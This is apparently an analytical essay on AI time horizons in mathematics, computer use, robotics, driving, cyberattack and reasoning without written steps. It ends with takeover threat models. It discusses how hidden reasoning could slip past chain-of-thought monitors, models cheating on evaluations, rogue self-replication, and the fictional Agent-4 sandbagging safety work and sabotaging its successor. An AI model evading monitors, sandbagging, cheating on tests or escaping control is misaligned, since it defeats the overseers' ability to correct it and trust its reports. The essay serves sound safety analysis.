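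One can still put the October success rate, 372 out of 4,000 or 9.3%, into METR's formula. With the usual slope of 0.6, that rate implies tasks about 14 times as long as the model's horizon. The horizon estimate is therefore just a guess about how long a typical problem on the list would take a mathematician, divided by 14. If the guess is one working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon is about 144 hours. If it is ten years, the horizon is about 1,440 hours.

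The Riemann proof is also hard to use as a data point because a time horizon describes a model working on its own. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from single prompts. Alpöge also decided where to look, starting in an easier area and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), but it is hard to say how much of the proof's length should count toward the model's horizon.

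In July 2025 METR suggested FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, as a future source of horizons because it left much more room for improvement than other question sets. By September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level. People could in principle be timed on those problems, but GPT-6 Astra fails too few of them to fit a curve. It fails often enough on open problems, but there are no human times for those. A usable horizon for mathematics would need problems between these two kinds in difficulty, which take a specialist weeks or months and which someone has finished under timed conditions.

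Without a horizon, performance has to be judged by the success rate, which depends heavily on which problems are included. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. Other releases give no rate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, and Willison (2026) remarked that the company did not say how many problems it had tried without success. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's research results as an existence proof. They show that AI can make highly significant contributions, but not how often or on what kinds of problem.

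A rate of 9% is extraordinary for problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve, but the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of them. Someone who had heard only about the Riemann hypothesis would probably guess a much higher rate, and people could make the same mistake in any domain where they hear mainly about the best results.

### Perception and control in computer use

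In 2025, inaccurate clicking seemed the obvious reason that models failed at computer tasks. Xie and colleagues had examined 550 failed attempts on OSWorld and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often planned the right steps in detail and then clicked in the wrong place.

If perfect clicking had turned every one of those failures into a success, a system that scored 40%, the level of May 2025, would have scored 85%. Its horizon would have been about 19 minutes instead of 97 seconds, by the simplified calculation used earlier, with every task 155 seconds long and a slope of 0.6. The software horizon would still have been about five times as long. This calculation favors the clicking explanation, because an attempt with a bad click may contain other mistakes too, and Xie and colleagues drew their sample from weaker models.

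WebArena is the stronger evidence that difficulty using a mouse doesn't explain models' short horizons in computer use. Models could read its web pages as text, yet METR found that their horizon there was also about 50 times shorter than in software. Some difficulties remain even with text. Grid Robotics mentions that websites and desktop programs can change while the model is working, hide part of their state, and make some actions impossible to undo.

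Results from 2026 suggest that problems with perception and clicking did matter, and that developers have largely fixed them for short tasks. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on the revised OSWorld with no text description of the screen and no separate way to run code. The best agent system of any kind scored 90.2%. Since about a tenth of the original tasks had serious errors, there may be little room left to improve.

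Models in 2025 scored well below the students' 72% on the original OSWorld, and the best models now score well above it. But 72% was a low score to beat, and the comparison is inexact because the instructions have been revised.

Results differ for longer tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Models can be given partial credit for the checkpoints they pass or marked strictly, which requires every checkpoint to pass (AnotherWrapper, *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, 2026). Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% with strict marking. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so the scores are not directly comparable with others. An agent from Simular shows a similar gap, with 73% on partial credit and 28% on strict marking.

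The horizon should be based on the strict score, because only that score counts finished work. If every task took 1.6 hours, a score of 41.7% would mean a horizon of about 65 minutes. The assumed slope makes little difference because the score is close to 50%, and slopes from 0.3 to 1.2 give horizons of 44 to 79 minutes. The best software horizon METR had measured by then was at least 16 hours, about 15 times the 65-minute estimate. If newer models can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, the ratio is closer to 37. The same rough method gave a ratio of about 60 in 2025.

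So the 2025 gap has closed for computer tasks that take a few minutes. For tasks of an hour or more, it has narrowed but is still large.

### Scarce data and slow practice in robotics

Robotics models have far less training data than programming models. Grid Robotics contrasts DROID, a collection of robot recordings, with the code from 54 million public repositories that OpenAI used to train Codex, an early programming model. Fifty people on three continents spent a year collecting DROID, which contains about 350 hours of interaction, or roughly nine working weeks for one person. Video of people doing things is much easier to collect, but it doesn't record how hard they press or grip.

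The shortage of robot data has turned out to be less of a barrier than it looked. With no training specific to the tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo when it controlled the robot directly, higher than all 40 publicly listed systems that researchers had trained for robot control. The comparison was not entirely fair, because Astra had a written recipe for the tasks and the trained systems did not. But a model from the previous generation had scored only 0.9% with the same controls, and the improvement between these two general models suggests that better reasoning and perception can make up for some of the missing data.

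But Astra solved none of the 11 locomotion tasks in RobotWorld, a broader benchmark. In HumanCLAW, where models direct a humanoid body around houses, the best model found its target in 65% of episodes but completed the task in only 17%. Most failures happened because the model lost track of its own body, even though it could use ready-made skills such as walking and climbing stairs. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

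Practice is also slow for physical tasks that simulators model poorly, such as those involving soft objects, liquids and some kinds of contact. A real robot has to practise these in real time, and a person or machine has to put the objects back after each attempt. Practice can be much faster where simulators are accurate. Thousands of simulated four-legged robots training in parallel can learn to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes.

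A moving world adds another difficulty, because it keeps changing while the model thinks. Many simulated tests avoid this by pausing while the model decides what to do. On the hard city routes of a benchmark called RT-Safe, eight models completed 19.8% of routes safely when the world paused and 0.7% when it kept running, and collisions rose twelvefold. Time horizons ignore how long the AI takes, which matters little in software, where models are usually faster than people. Using simulations of realistic delays, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, well under the human median. But in a test with a real robot arm, cited by Grid Robotics, AI agents took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person does in 20 seconds.

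### Robots in 2026

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reported a two-minute coffee-making horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 60 times shorter than its software horizon. The note doesn't describe the test, so the number is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Later results are success rates, not horizons, and they vary enormously with the breadth of the test.

| System | Work | Success rate |
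|---|---|---|
| Sunday Robotics | folding laundry in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | picking and packing car parts | 96% |
| Dyna-2 | customers' jobs at new sites | 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ten household and industrial tasks, simulated humanoid | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | RoboQuest, kitchen tasks that require exploration, simulated | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | RobotWorld, many kinds of task and robot body | 19.0% |

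The car parts come from a proof of concept that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, in which a humanoid robot worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The 61% comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an AI benchmarking firm that gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With that few episodes, chance could move the score by about ten points in either direction. Grid Robotics collects the other results.

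The figures at the top of the table are for robots that do one kind of job, in most cases after a lot of training for it. Packing parts all day at 96% does not give a robot a long time horizon, just as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Each part is a separate job of perhaps a few seconds or minutes, and the robot does not have to remember or plan much from one to the next.

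Robot systems that do well on one test can also do much worse when conditions change. Trained systems that scored above 90% on a benchmark called LIBERO dropped to about 50% on a version that changed the scenes and instructions. In another study, changes to the hardware alone, such as the camera mounting and the gripper pads, cut the average success rate of eight systems from 93% to 51%. Performance also varies widely between benchmarks. In an index of 22 robot benchmarks, 23 models rank in the top three on at least one, and 13 of those rank in the bottom half on another.

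Measuring a general physical horizon would require timing skilled people on a wide range of physical tasks and then running one robot system on all of them. Grid Robotics recommends measuring the length of robots' work this way, following METR, and separately reporting how long the robot took and how much help it had. Most of the longer demonstrations so far are companies' own, such as an hour of work in a laundry room by Dyna Robotics. Grid Robotics knows of no robot that has done an ongoing job in an unstructured setting without people stepping in to fix its work.

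### Self-driving

Self-driving cars are the most mature example of AI succeeding at a narrow physical task. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, long before it earned much money, and METR finds the claim hard to interpret. METR gives a driving horizon only for Tesla's system, and that horizon was doubling about every 20 months in 2025. At that rate, it would have grown by about 80% between July 2025 and December 2026.

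A 50% horizon is a poor guide to when a self-driving car is ready, because passengers need a success rate much closer to 100%. If failures occur at a constant rate, a car with a 50% horizon of h minutes completes a t-minute trip without a failure with probability 2^(−t/h). To complete 99.99% of 20-minute trips, it would need a horizon of about 2,300 hours. A two-hour horizon, which would be respectable in software, would mean failing on about one 20-minute trip in nine.

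The same arithmetic may explain part of the slow growth. Each time a car's failures become half as common, its developers need twice as many miles to observe the next one. Developers of a coding model can create harder tasks to get more failures, but a car company has to wait for unusual events on the road or try to imagine and simulate them. Tesla's own choices may matter as much, and its record isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

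### Whether lagging domains catch up

Computer use is the best test so far, and it seems to be catching up with software. On the rough estimates above, its horizon rose from 97 seconds in May 2025 to about 65 minutes by September 2026, a little over five doublings in 16 months, or one every three months. Software had reached a one-hour horizon with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so computer use is now about a year and a half behind, compared with roughly two years or more in 2025. These figures are approximate because the benchmark changed and Anthropic changed the grading, but the horizon would not have come anywhere near an hour if progress had stalled.

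Scores on robot benchmarks have also risen quickly. Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, an AI agent using it scored 94% on the altered version of LIBERO that had halved the scores of trained systems. Gains like this come from general models, so lagging domains can benefit from progress that developers made for other reasons.

Simulated scores are a weak basis for predicting real work. One system's score on RoboDojo fell from 47% to 1% when researchers counted only successes within the benchmark's normal step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after that limit. A kitchen robot or a self-driving car doesn't get unlimited extra time.

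The causes of the gaps probably won't all fade at the same speed. Better models have already reduced the problems of reading a screen, clicking accurately and working with little robot data. They help less with the cost of real-world practice, the damage from irreversible mistakes and the need to react in real time. Longer thinking makes it harder to react in time unless the model also gets faster. This suggests that time horizons for computer use will keep catching up with those for software, while performance on physical tasks will improve quickly in simulation and more slowly wherever the work has to be fast and reliable. The evidence for the forecast about physical tasks is thin, since it comes mostly from one company's cars and from robot tests that are only months old.

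## Horizons for cyberattack and for reasoning that is not written out

METR compared the domains above largely because published scores for them already existed. Other researchers have measured two horizons because they might signal danger. One is the length of cyberattack tasks that an AI system can complete, which has grown about as fast as the software horizon. The other is the difficulty of problems that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, which has grown much more slowly.

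### From six minutes to three hours

An early estimate for cyberattack came from a hobby project, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two contain command-line tasks that take an expert between one second and four minutes. The other three contain capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which contestants break into a practice system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. The first team to solve the hardest challenge took 25 hours.

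The best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes on these tasks, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. METR's software horizon was about ten times as long. Peters suggests hacking may really be harder for models, because it involves long stretches of exploration with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attempt.

The human times may explain much of the gap instead. Only 40 of the tasks had recorded times, each from the first team to solve the task in an international competition. Such teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hires. Peters, a software engineer with no security background, used the competition times as a reference when estimating many of the others, often with help from an AI model. In a discussion of the post, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the short horizons.

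Each model also had only one attempt at each task, and could use its tools at most 25 times on the harder puzzles. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than larger ones, which Peters attributes to chance.

Peters says that he and Jack Payne then set out to fix these problems with repeated attempts, time estimates from professionals, and tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. Their work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. Its 2026 study has 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals, according to a summary of Clark's *Import AI 452*. The best models had horizons of 3.1 hours (OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex) and 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

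The increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is 32-fold, but o4-mini and Opus 4.6 were released only about ten months apart. At one doubling every five months, the horizon would have grown fourfold in that time, to 24 minutes. The new models were somewhat ahead of Lyptus's trend, but most of the remaining factor of eight probably comes from the new tasks, human times and working limits. The two studies' estimates of the recent growth rate are nearly the same, despite the large difference in the horizons they report.

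The gap between software and cyber horizons also looks much smaller in the newer study. Cotra reported a 12-hour software horizon for Opus 4.6, which is less than four times the model's cyber horizon. The lower end of METR's interval for the software horizon is less than twice the cyber horizon.

### The UK government's estimates

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier AI models, measures 80% horizons on its own collection of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

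In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds the same jump in an index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead.

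AISI could not tell how long the new models' horizons were. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. METR's software suite ran out of hard tasks in the same month.

Cheating could also inflate these scores. Peters several times caught models searching the web for published solutions, until a change to the network settings stopped them. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can block the cheating or discount the result only if they notice it.

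### How a token budget changes a horizon

AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating its horizon. The cap keeps results comparable over time, and without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But the cap also makes the estimated horizon much shorter.

When Lyptus reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of this increase may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. Assuming METR's usual slope of 0.6, success on 3.1-hour tasks rose from 50% to 74%. If attempts were independent, two attempts with a 50% chance each would give 75% even without a larger budget.

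But the results of repeated attempts at the same task are not that random. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and always failed another third. If a model does the same and has even odds on the rest, a second attempt raises its success rate only from 50% to 58%. So the extra tokens probably account for most of the gain.

AISI's later work avoids this problem by calculating horizons at different budgets from the same attempts, counting only the successes reached within each budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which models got five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and received feedback on whether they had succeeded. When a model's working text grew too long, a summary replaced the older part so that the model could continue.

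AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task in the suite is still 12 hours. Only about 8% of the tasks needed ten million tokens or more, but this is consistent with a sevenfold longer horizon. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, success on two-hour tasks only has to rise from 80% to 96%.

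Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap affects them first. AISI's rule of thumb is that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. These figures are only rough magnitudes, because they rise faster than the relationship AISI fitted to its data, in which tokens grow at most in proportion to human time. The number of tokens needed for a given task length also varies, and Mythos Preview finished tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens.

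A larger token budget also makes the measured time horizon grow faster, because newer models gain more from it. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly didn't help them. According to AISI, the best models since November 2025 have been able to use budgets 10 to 50 times larger productively.

According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon for models released over the past year doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. At the middle of each range, the horizon would grow 25-fold in a year with the smaller number of tokens and almost 280-fold with the larger. Neither rate is a safe basis for a forecast, because both come from a handful of models and include the sudden jump in spring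 2026.

| Estimate | Limit per attempt | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 25 tool uses | 6 minutes at 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 2 million tokens | 3.1 to 3.2 hours at 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 2.5 million tokens | about 2 hours at 80% | 67 to 91 days over the past year |
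| AISI, mid-2026 | 50 million tokens | about 14 hours at 80% | 40 to 50 days over the past year |

AISI finds that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking, and that they made little difference on a medical benchmark. The ratio between two domains' horizons can therefore depend on the token budget used to measure them. The larger budget seems more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens if a few more dollars would complete the attack.

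### Attacks on whole networks

A capture-the-flag puzzle tests one or two skills at a time, whereas an attack on an organisation involves many steps that depend on one another. AISI tests models on such attacks in simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network without active defenders, starting after the attacker has gained a foothold.

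AISI's first paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers models released up to February 2026. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps, equivalent by the paper's estimate to about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. Those 22 steps were two-thirds of the total but less than half of the work, so counting steps can make a model look closer to finishing than it is.

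AISI now puts the expert time for the range at about 20 hours. This revision would lengthen any horizon based on the range by over 40%, with no change in the models.

By the end of April 2026, Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in six of ten. With so few runs, the improvement could be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten runs. In the first paper, the most recent models had averaged fewer than two of that range's seven steps.

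No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that succeed more than half the time with a higher limit.

If The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours, six successes in ten attempts would imply a 50% horizon of about 32 hours at METR's usual slope. AISI doesn't calculate a horizon this way, because it had only two ranges and one task can't show how success changes with length. Still, the result suggests that models can combine many of the skills they show on isolated tasks, at least when nobody is trying to stop them.

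Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that the best such model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Lyptus puts the lag at 5.7 months. In a joint British and American test, another downloadable model, Kimi K3, was well behind the leaders (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts.

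AI systems with short horizons have still been useful in real attacks directed by people. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent for espionage against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Peters recounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. But people chose the targets and directed the campaign, which a misaligned system acting alone would have to do itself.

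### The models of autumn 2026

No one has published a cyber time horizon for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. The main evidence on them is their results on Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI spent five months building. It is harder than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did.

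GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run.

These results can't be turned into a horizon, because AISI has not published an expert time for Zero Energy and cannot say exactly how much harder it is than The Last Ones. Even with an expert time, 12 successes in 12 runs would give only a lower limit on the horizon. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12, so the 80% horizon is probably at least about as long as Zero Energy takes an expert.

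The test also leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was watching the network and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. A set-up error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do, which is appropriate for measuring ability but not for predicting ordinary use.

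The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is large, but the difficulty labels below "Elite" barely predict success, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. If the time humans need predicted success equally badly, a time horizon for these challenges would mean very little.

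### Answers without written reasoning

Language models usually work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit because the model can use those results when producing later tokens.

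Whether a model writes out its reasoning matters for safety because people, or other AI systems, can read the written steps. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes OpenAI's monitoring of complete records of the model's work, including its chain of thought. The monitors would have a chance to catch a harmful plan if the model had to write it out in order to act on it, but not if the model could do all the planning internally.

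ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured how much models can do internally. The test uses easy competition-style mathematics problems and makes the model give its answer immediately, with no written working. The rest follows METR's method. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

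Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical AIME contestant; nobody timed people on the problems. As with METR's human times, an error by the same factor in all these estimates would change the horizon but not the doubling time.

A paper from June 2026 found a similar or slower pace. The horizon doubled roughly once a year, with doubling times from 246 to 387 days depending on the category of task. The earlier estimate for mathematics, nine months (about 274 days), falls within that range.

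At those rates, a 3.5-minute horizon would take between about 2.8 and 4.3 years to reach one hour. Opus 4.5's software horizon was 5.3 hours, about 90 times its horizon for mathematics without written reasoning. If software horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the mathematics horizon doubles once a year, the ratio between them will grow about fivefold each year. The longest tasks that models can complete would then depend more and more on steps they write down. That would help with monitoring models, but it would be far from guaranteeing that monitoring works.

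But a harmful decision may not take much thought. A few minutes of a good student's reasoning is enough to notice a chance to leave a flaw in some code and decide to take it. A complicated plan lasting several days is harder to carry out without writing out the reasoning, but many damaging acts are simpler. Skill at mathematics problems is also only a rough proxy for a model's skill at deception or planning, which could be better or worse.

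The test covers a single immediate answer, whereas an agent at work produces thousands of tokens of code, notes and messages. It can do a little hidden reasoning at each token and carry the results forward in ordinary-looking text. Over a long task, the agent might therefore form a plan too long for one answer without stating it in plain words.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, its chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an action, and training that penalises suspicious thoughts might teach the model to hide them. The horizon estimates how much reasoning a model can do without text, but it doesn't measure whether the text is truthful or whether a monitor would understand it.

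The measurement can also understate what models can do, as a small token budget does for hacking. Many recent models solve more problems without written reasoning when meaningless filler text follows the question in the prompt, although models from before 2024 gained nothing from it. The trend also depends on how current models work. A design that passed its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into text could suddenly extend unwritten reasoning, and a trend fitted to older designs would not predict this.

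### Growth compared with the headline horizon

AISI's 80% cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 until early 2026, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% software horizon over a similar period. This is the fairest comparison between hacking and software because it uses the same reliability and nearly the same period. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the doubling times are effectively the same. This is unsurprising, since hacking draws heavily on programming skill and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

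The two rates may have diverged a little since then. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, with an interval of roughly 64 to 149. AISI's doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the small token budget falls within that interval, but its 40 to 50 days at the large budget falls below it. The headline rate is therefore a reasonable guide to growth in hacking ability, though it is more likely to be too slow than too fast.

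The headline horizon is a poor guide to reasoning without written steps. Even the fastest-growing category in the June 2026 paper took 246 days to double, more than twice as long as the headline horizon takes now. The horizon without written reasoning grows 1.9- to 2.8-fold a year, compared with about tenfold for the headline horizon.

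## Which abilities takeover and disempowerment would require

Hacking and unwritten reasoning could both help a misaligned system gain power, but neither would be enough. A takeover might also require money, computers, human helpers or weapons, and humans could lose control of their future without any AI system attacking anything. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, each requiring AI systems to have certain abilities. For most of these abilities, nobody has measured a time horizon.

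### Automating AI research

One route begins inside an AI company, where AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which do the research faster, until some system is far better than people at everything a takeover would need. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of this route at a fictional company, with four milestones. AI first does all the coding that the best human engineer in AI research can do, faster and more cheaply. It then does the same for all the thinking that AI research involves, becomes vastly better than any human researcher, and finally becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

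In the scenario, the last milestone comes nine months after the first. Its forecasters have since changed their dates several times. Their new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the old model had predicted.

In March 2027 the fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. One missing ability is research taste, the judgment of what to study next and which experiments to run. An earlier model in the story is almost as good as the top experts at building experiments, but its taste matches only the 25th percentile of the company's scientists. Taste lags because feedback on it takes longer to arrive and there is less data to learn from.

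METR's time horizons cover the coding and some of the engineering. They don't cover research taste, and human time would be a poor measure of it, because a researcher may save a year of work by spending a minute choosing the right experiment.

Even for coding, nobody knows how long a time horizon full automation requires. The forecast in *AI 2027* extends METR's trend to tasks that would take a person years, at an 80% success rate, but the required horizon is highly uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the AI Futures Project model's assumption about whether time horizon growth is accelerating could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research would probably give much tighter forecasts. Those estimates would also reflect research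 taste, since badly chosen experiments slow research down.

### Surviving outside the developer's control

An AI system might instead copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control and keep itself running there. METR has analysed this possibility under the name rogue replication, and AISI has built a benchmark for it called RepliBench. In *AI 2027*, the company's safety team finds that one model might be able to break into AI servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though nobody knows how well it would do over the following weeks. Such a system would also have to keep stealing computing power or earn the money to rent it.

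Existing tests of self-replication don't measure how long the tasks take humans. *SOCK* (2025) grades models by the level they reach, from copying files to spreading across a network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports how often a model made a working copy of itself on another machine. One downloadable model did so in 19% of runs.

Human time would suit copying, because one could time an engineer setting up a model on a new server. Survival has no endpoint, so a better measure for it would be the one METR used for driving, the time until something goes wrong. If people had a 5% chance each week of finding and shutting down a given copy, that copy would have about a 50% chance of lasting 13 weeks. The figure would depend as much on how hard people were looking as on the model. If copies multiply faster than people can shut them down, the group survives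 even if no single copy lasts long.

Survival is still well short of takeover. A model hiding on rented servers would need some way to turn its freedom into power.

### Sabotage from inside an organisation

A misaligned system doesn't have to escape if people already trust it with important work. Anthropic's definition of sabotage risk, quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The action could be small, such as hiding a flaw in the code that trains the next model. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* places the threat at roughly human-level AI, below superintelligence.

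In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is the first system to work against the company that built it. It has no reason to leave its data centre, because the company already lets it help design the next model and run the firm's cybersecurity. It does most of its work well but holds back on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make the next model loyal to itself.

This route needs less hacking, money and persuasion than the others because the organisation supplies the access. The system has to be good enough at its job to earn that access, and it has to judge which small changes will matter later. Above all, it has to hide what it is doing, which Agent-4 only partly manages in the story. Researchers notice that adding random noise to the model improves its work on some safety tasks, as though it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also raise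 alarms. A model could keep its plans out of its written reasoning and still fail both checks.

Real models have cheated, but this doesn't show that they can hide it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's investigation of whether AI systems could start unauthorised operations inside AI companies. It quotes METR as finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often flagrantly. Flagrant cheating is the easiest kind to catch, so we can learn little from how often it happens about how well models conceal things when they try.

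### Seizing power by money, persuasion or force

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a broader account of what a misaligned system would need to compete with humans for power. The systems that worry Carlsmith outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which means they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power would let them do. Long software tasks test planning to some extent, but they don't test strategic awareness.

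Carlsmith then lists eleven factors that could help such a system: improving its own abilities, secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, new technology, coordination between copies, and the capacity for destruction. The list is illustrative, and a system wouldn't need every factor. It could pay people it couldn't persuade, and general-purpose robots would reduce its need for people. It might even get most of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services.

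All of this is harder against stronger opposition. Carlsmith points out that outperforming the best individuals doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI systems of their own, and that skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of the time. A time horizon, by contrast, compares a model with one professional on tasks that don't change from year to year. Cyber horizons could therefore double while a model's chance of breaking into a well-run bank fell, if the bank's defences improved enough.

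Skill also can't remove every physical delay. New technology may need laboratories and experiments, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Carlsmith has not yet heard of an ability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People steer these systems deliberately as voters and consumers, and also without trying, because companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

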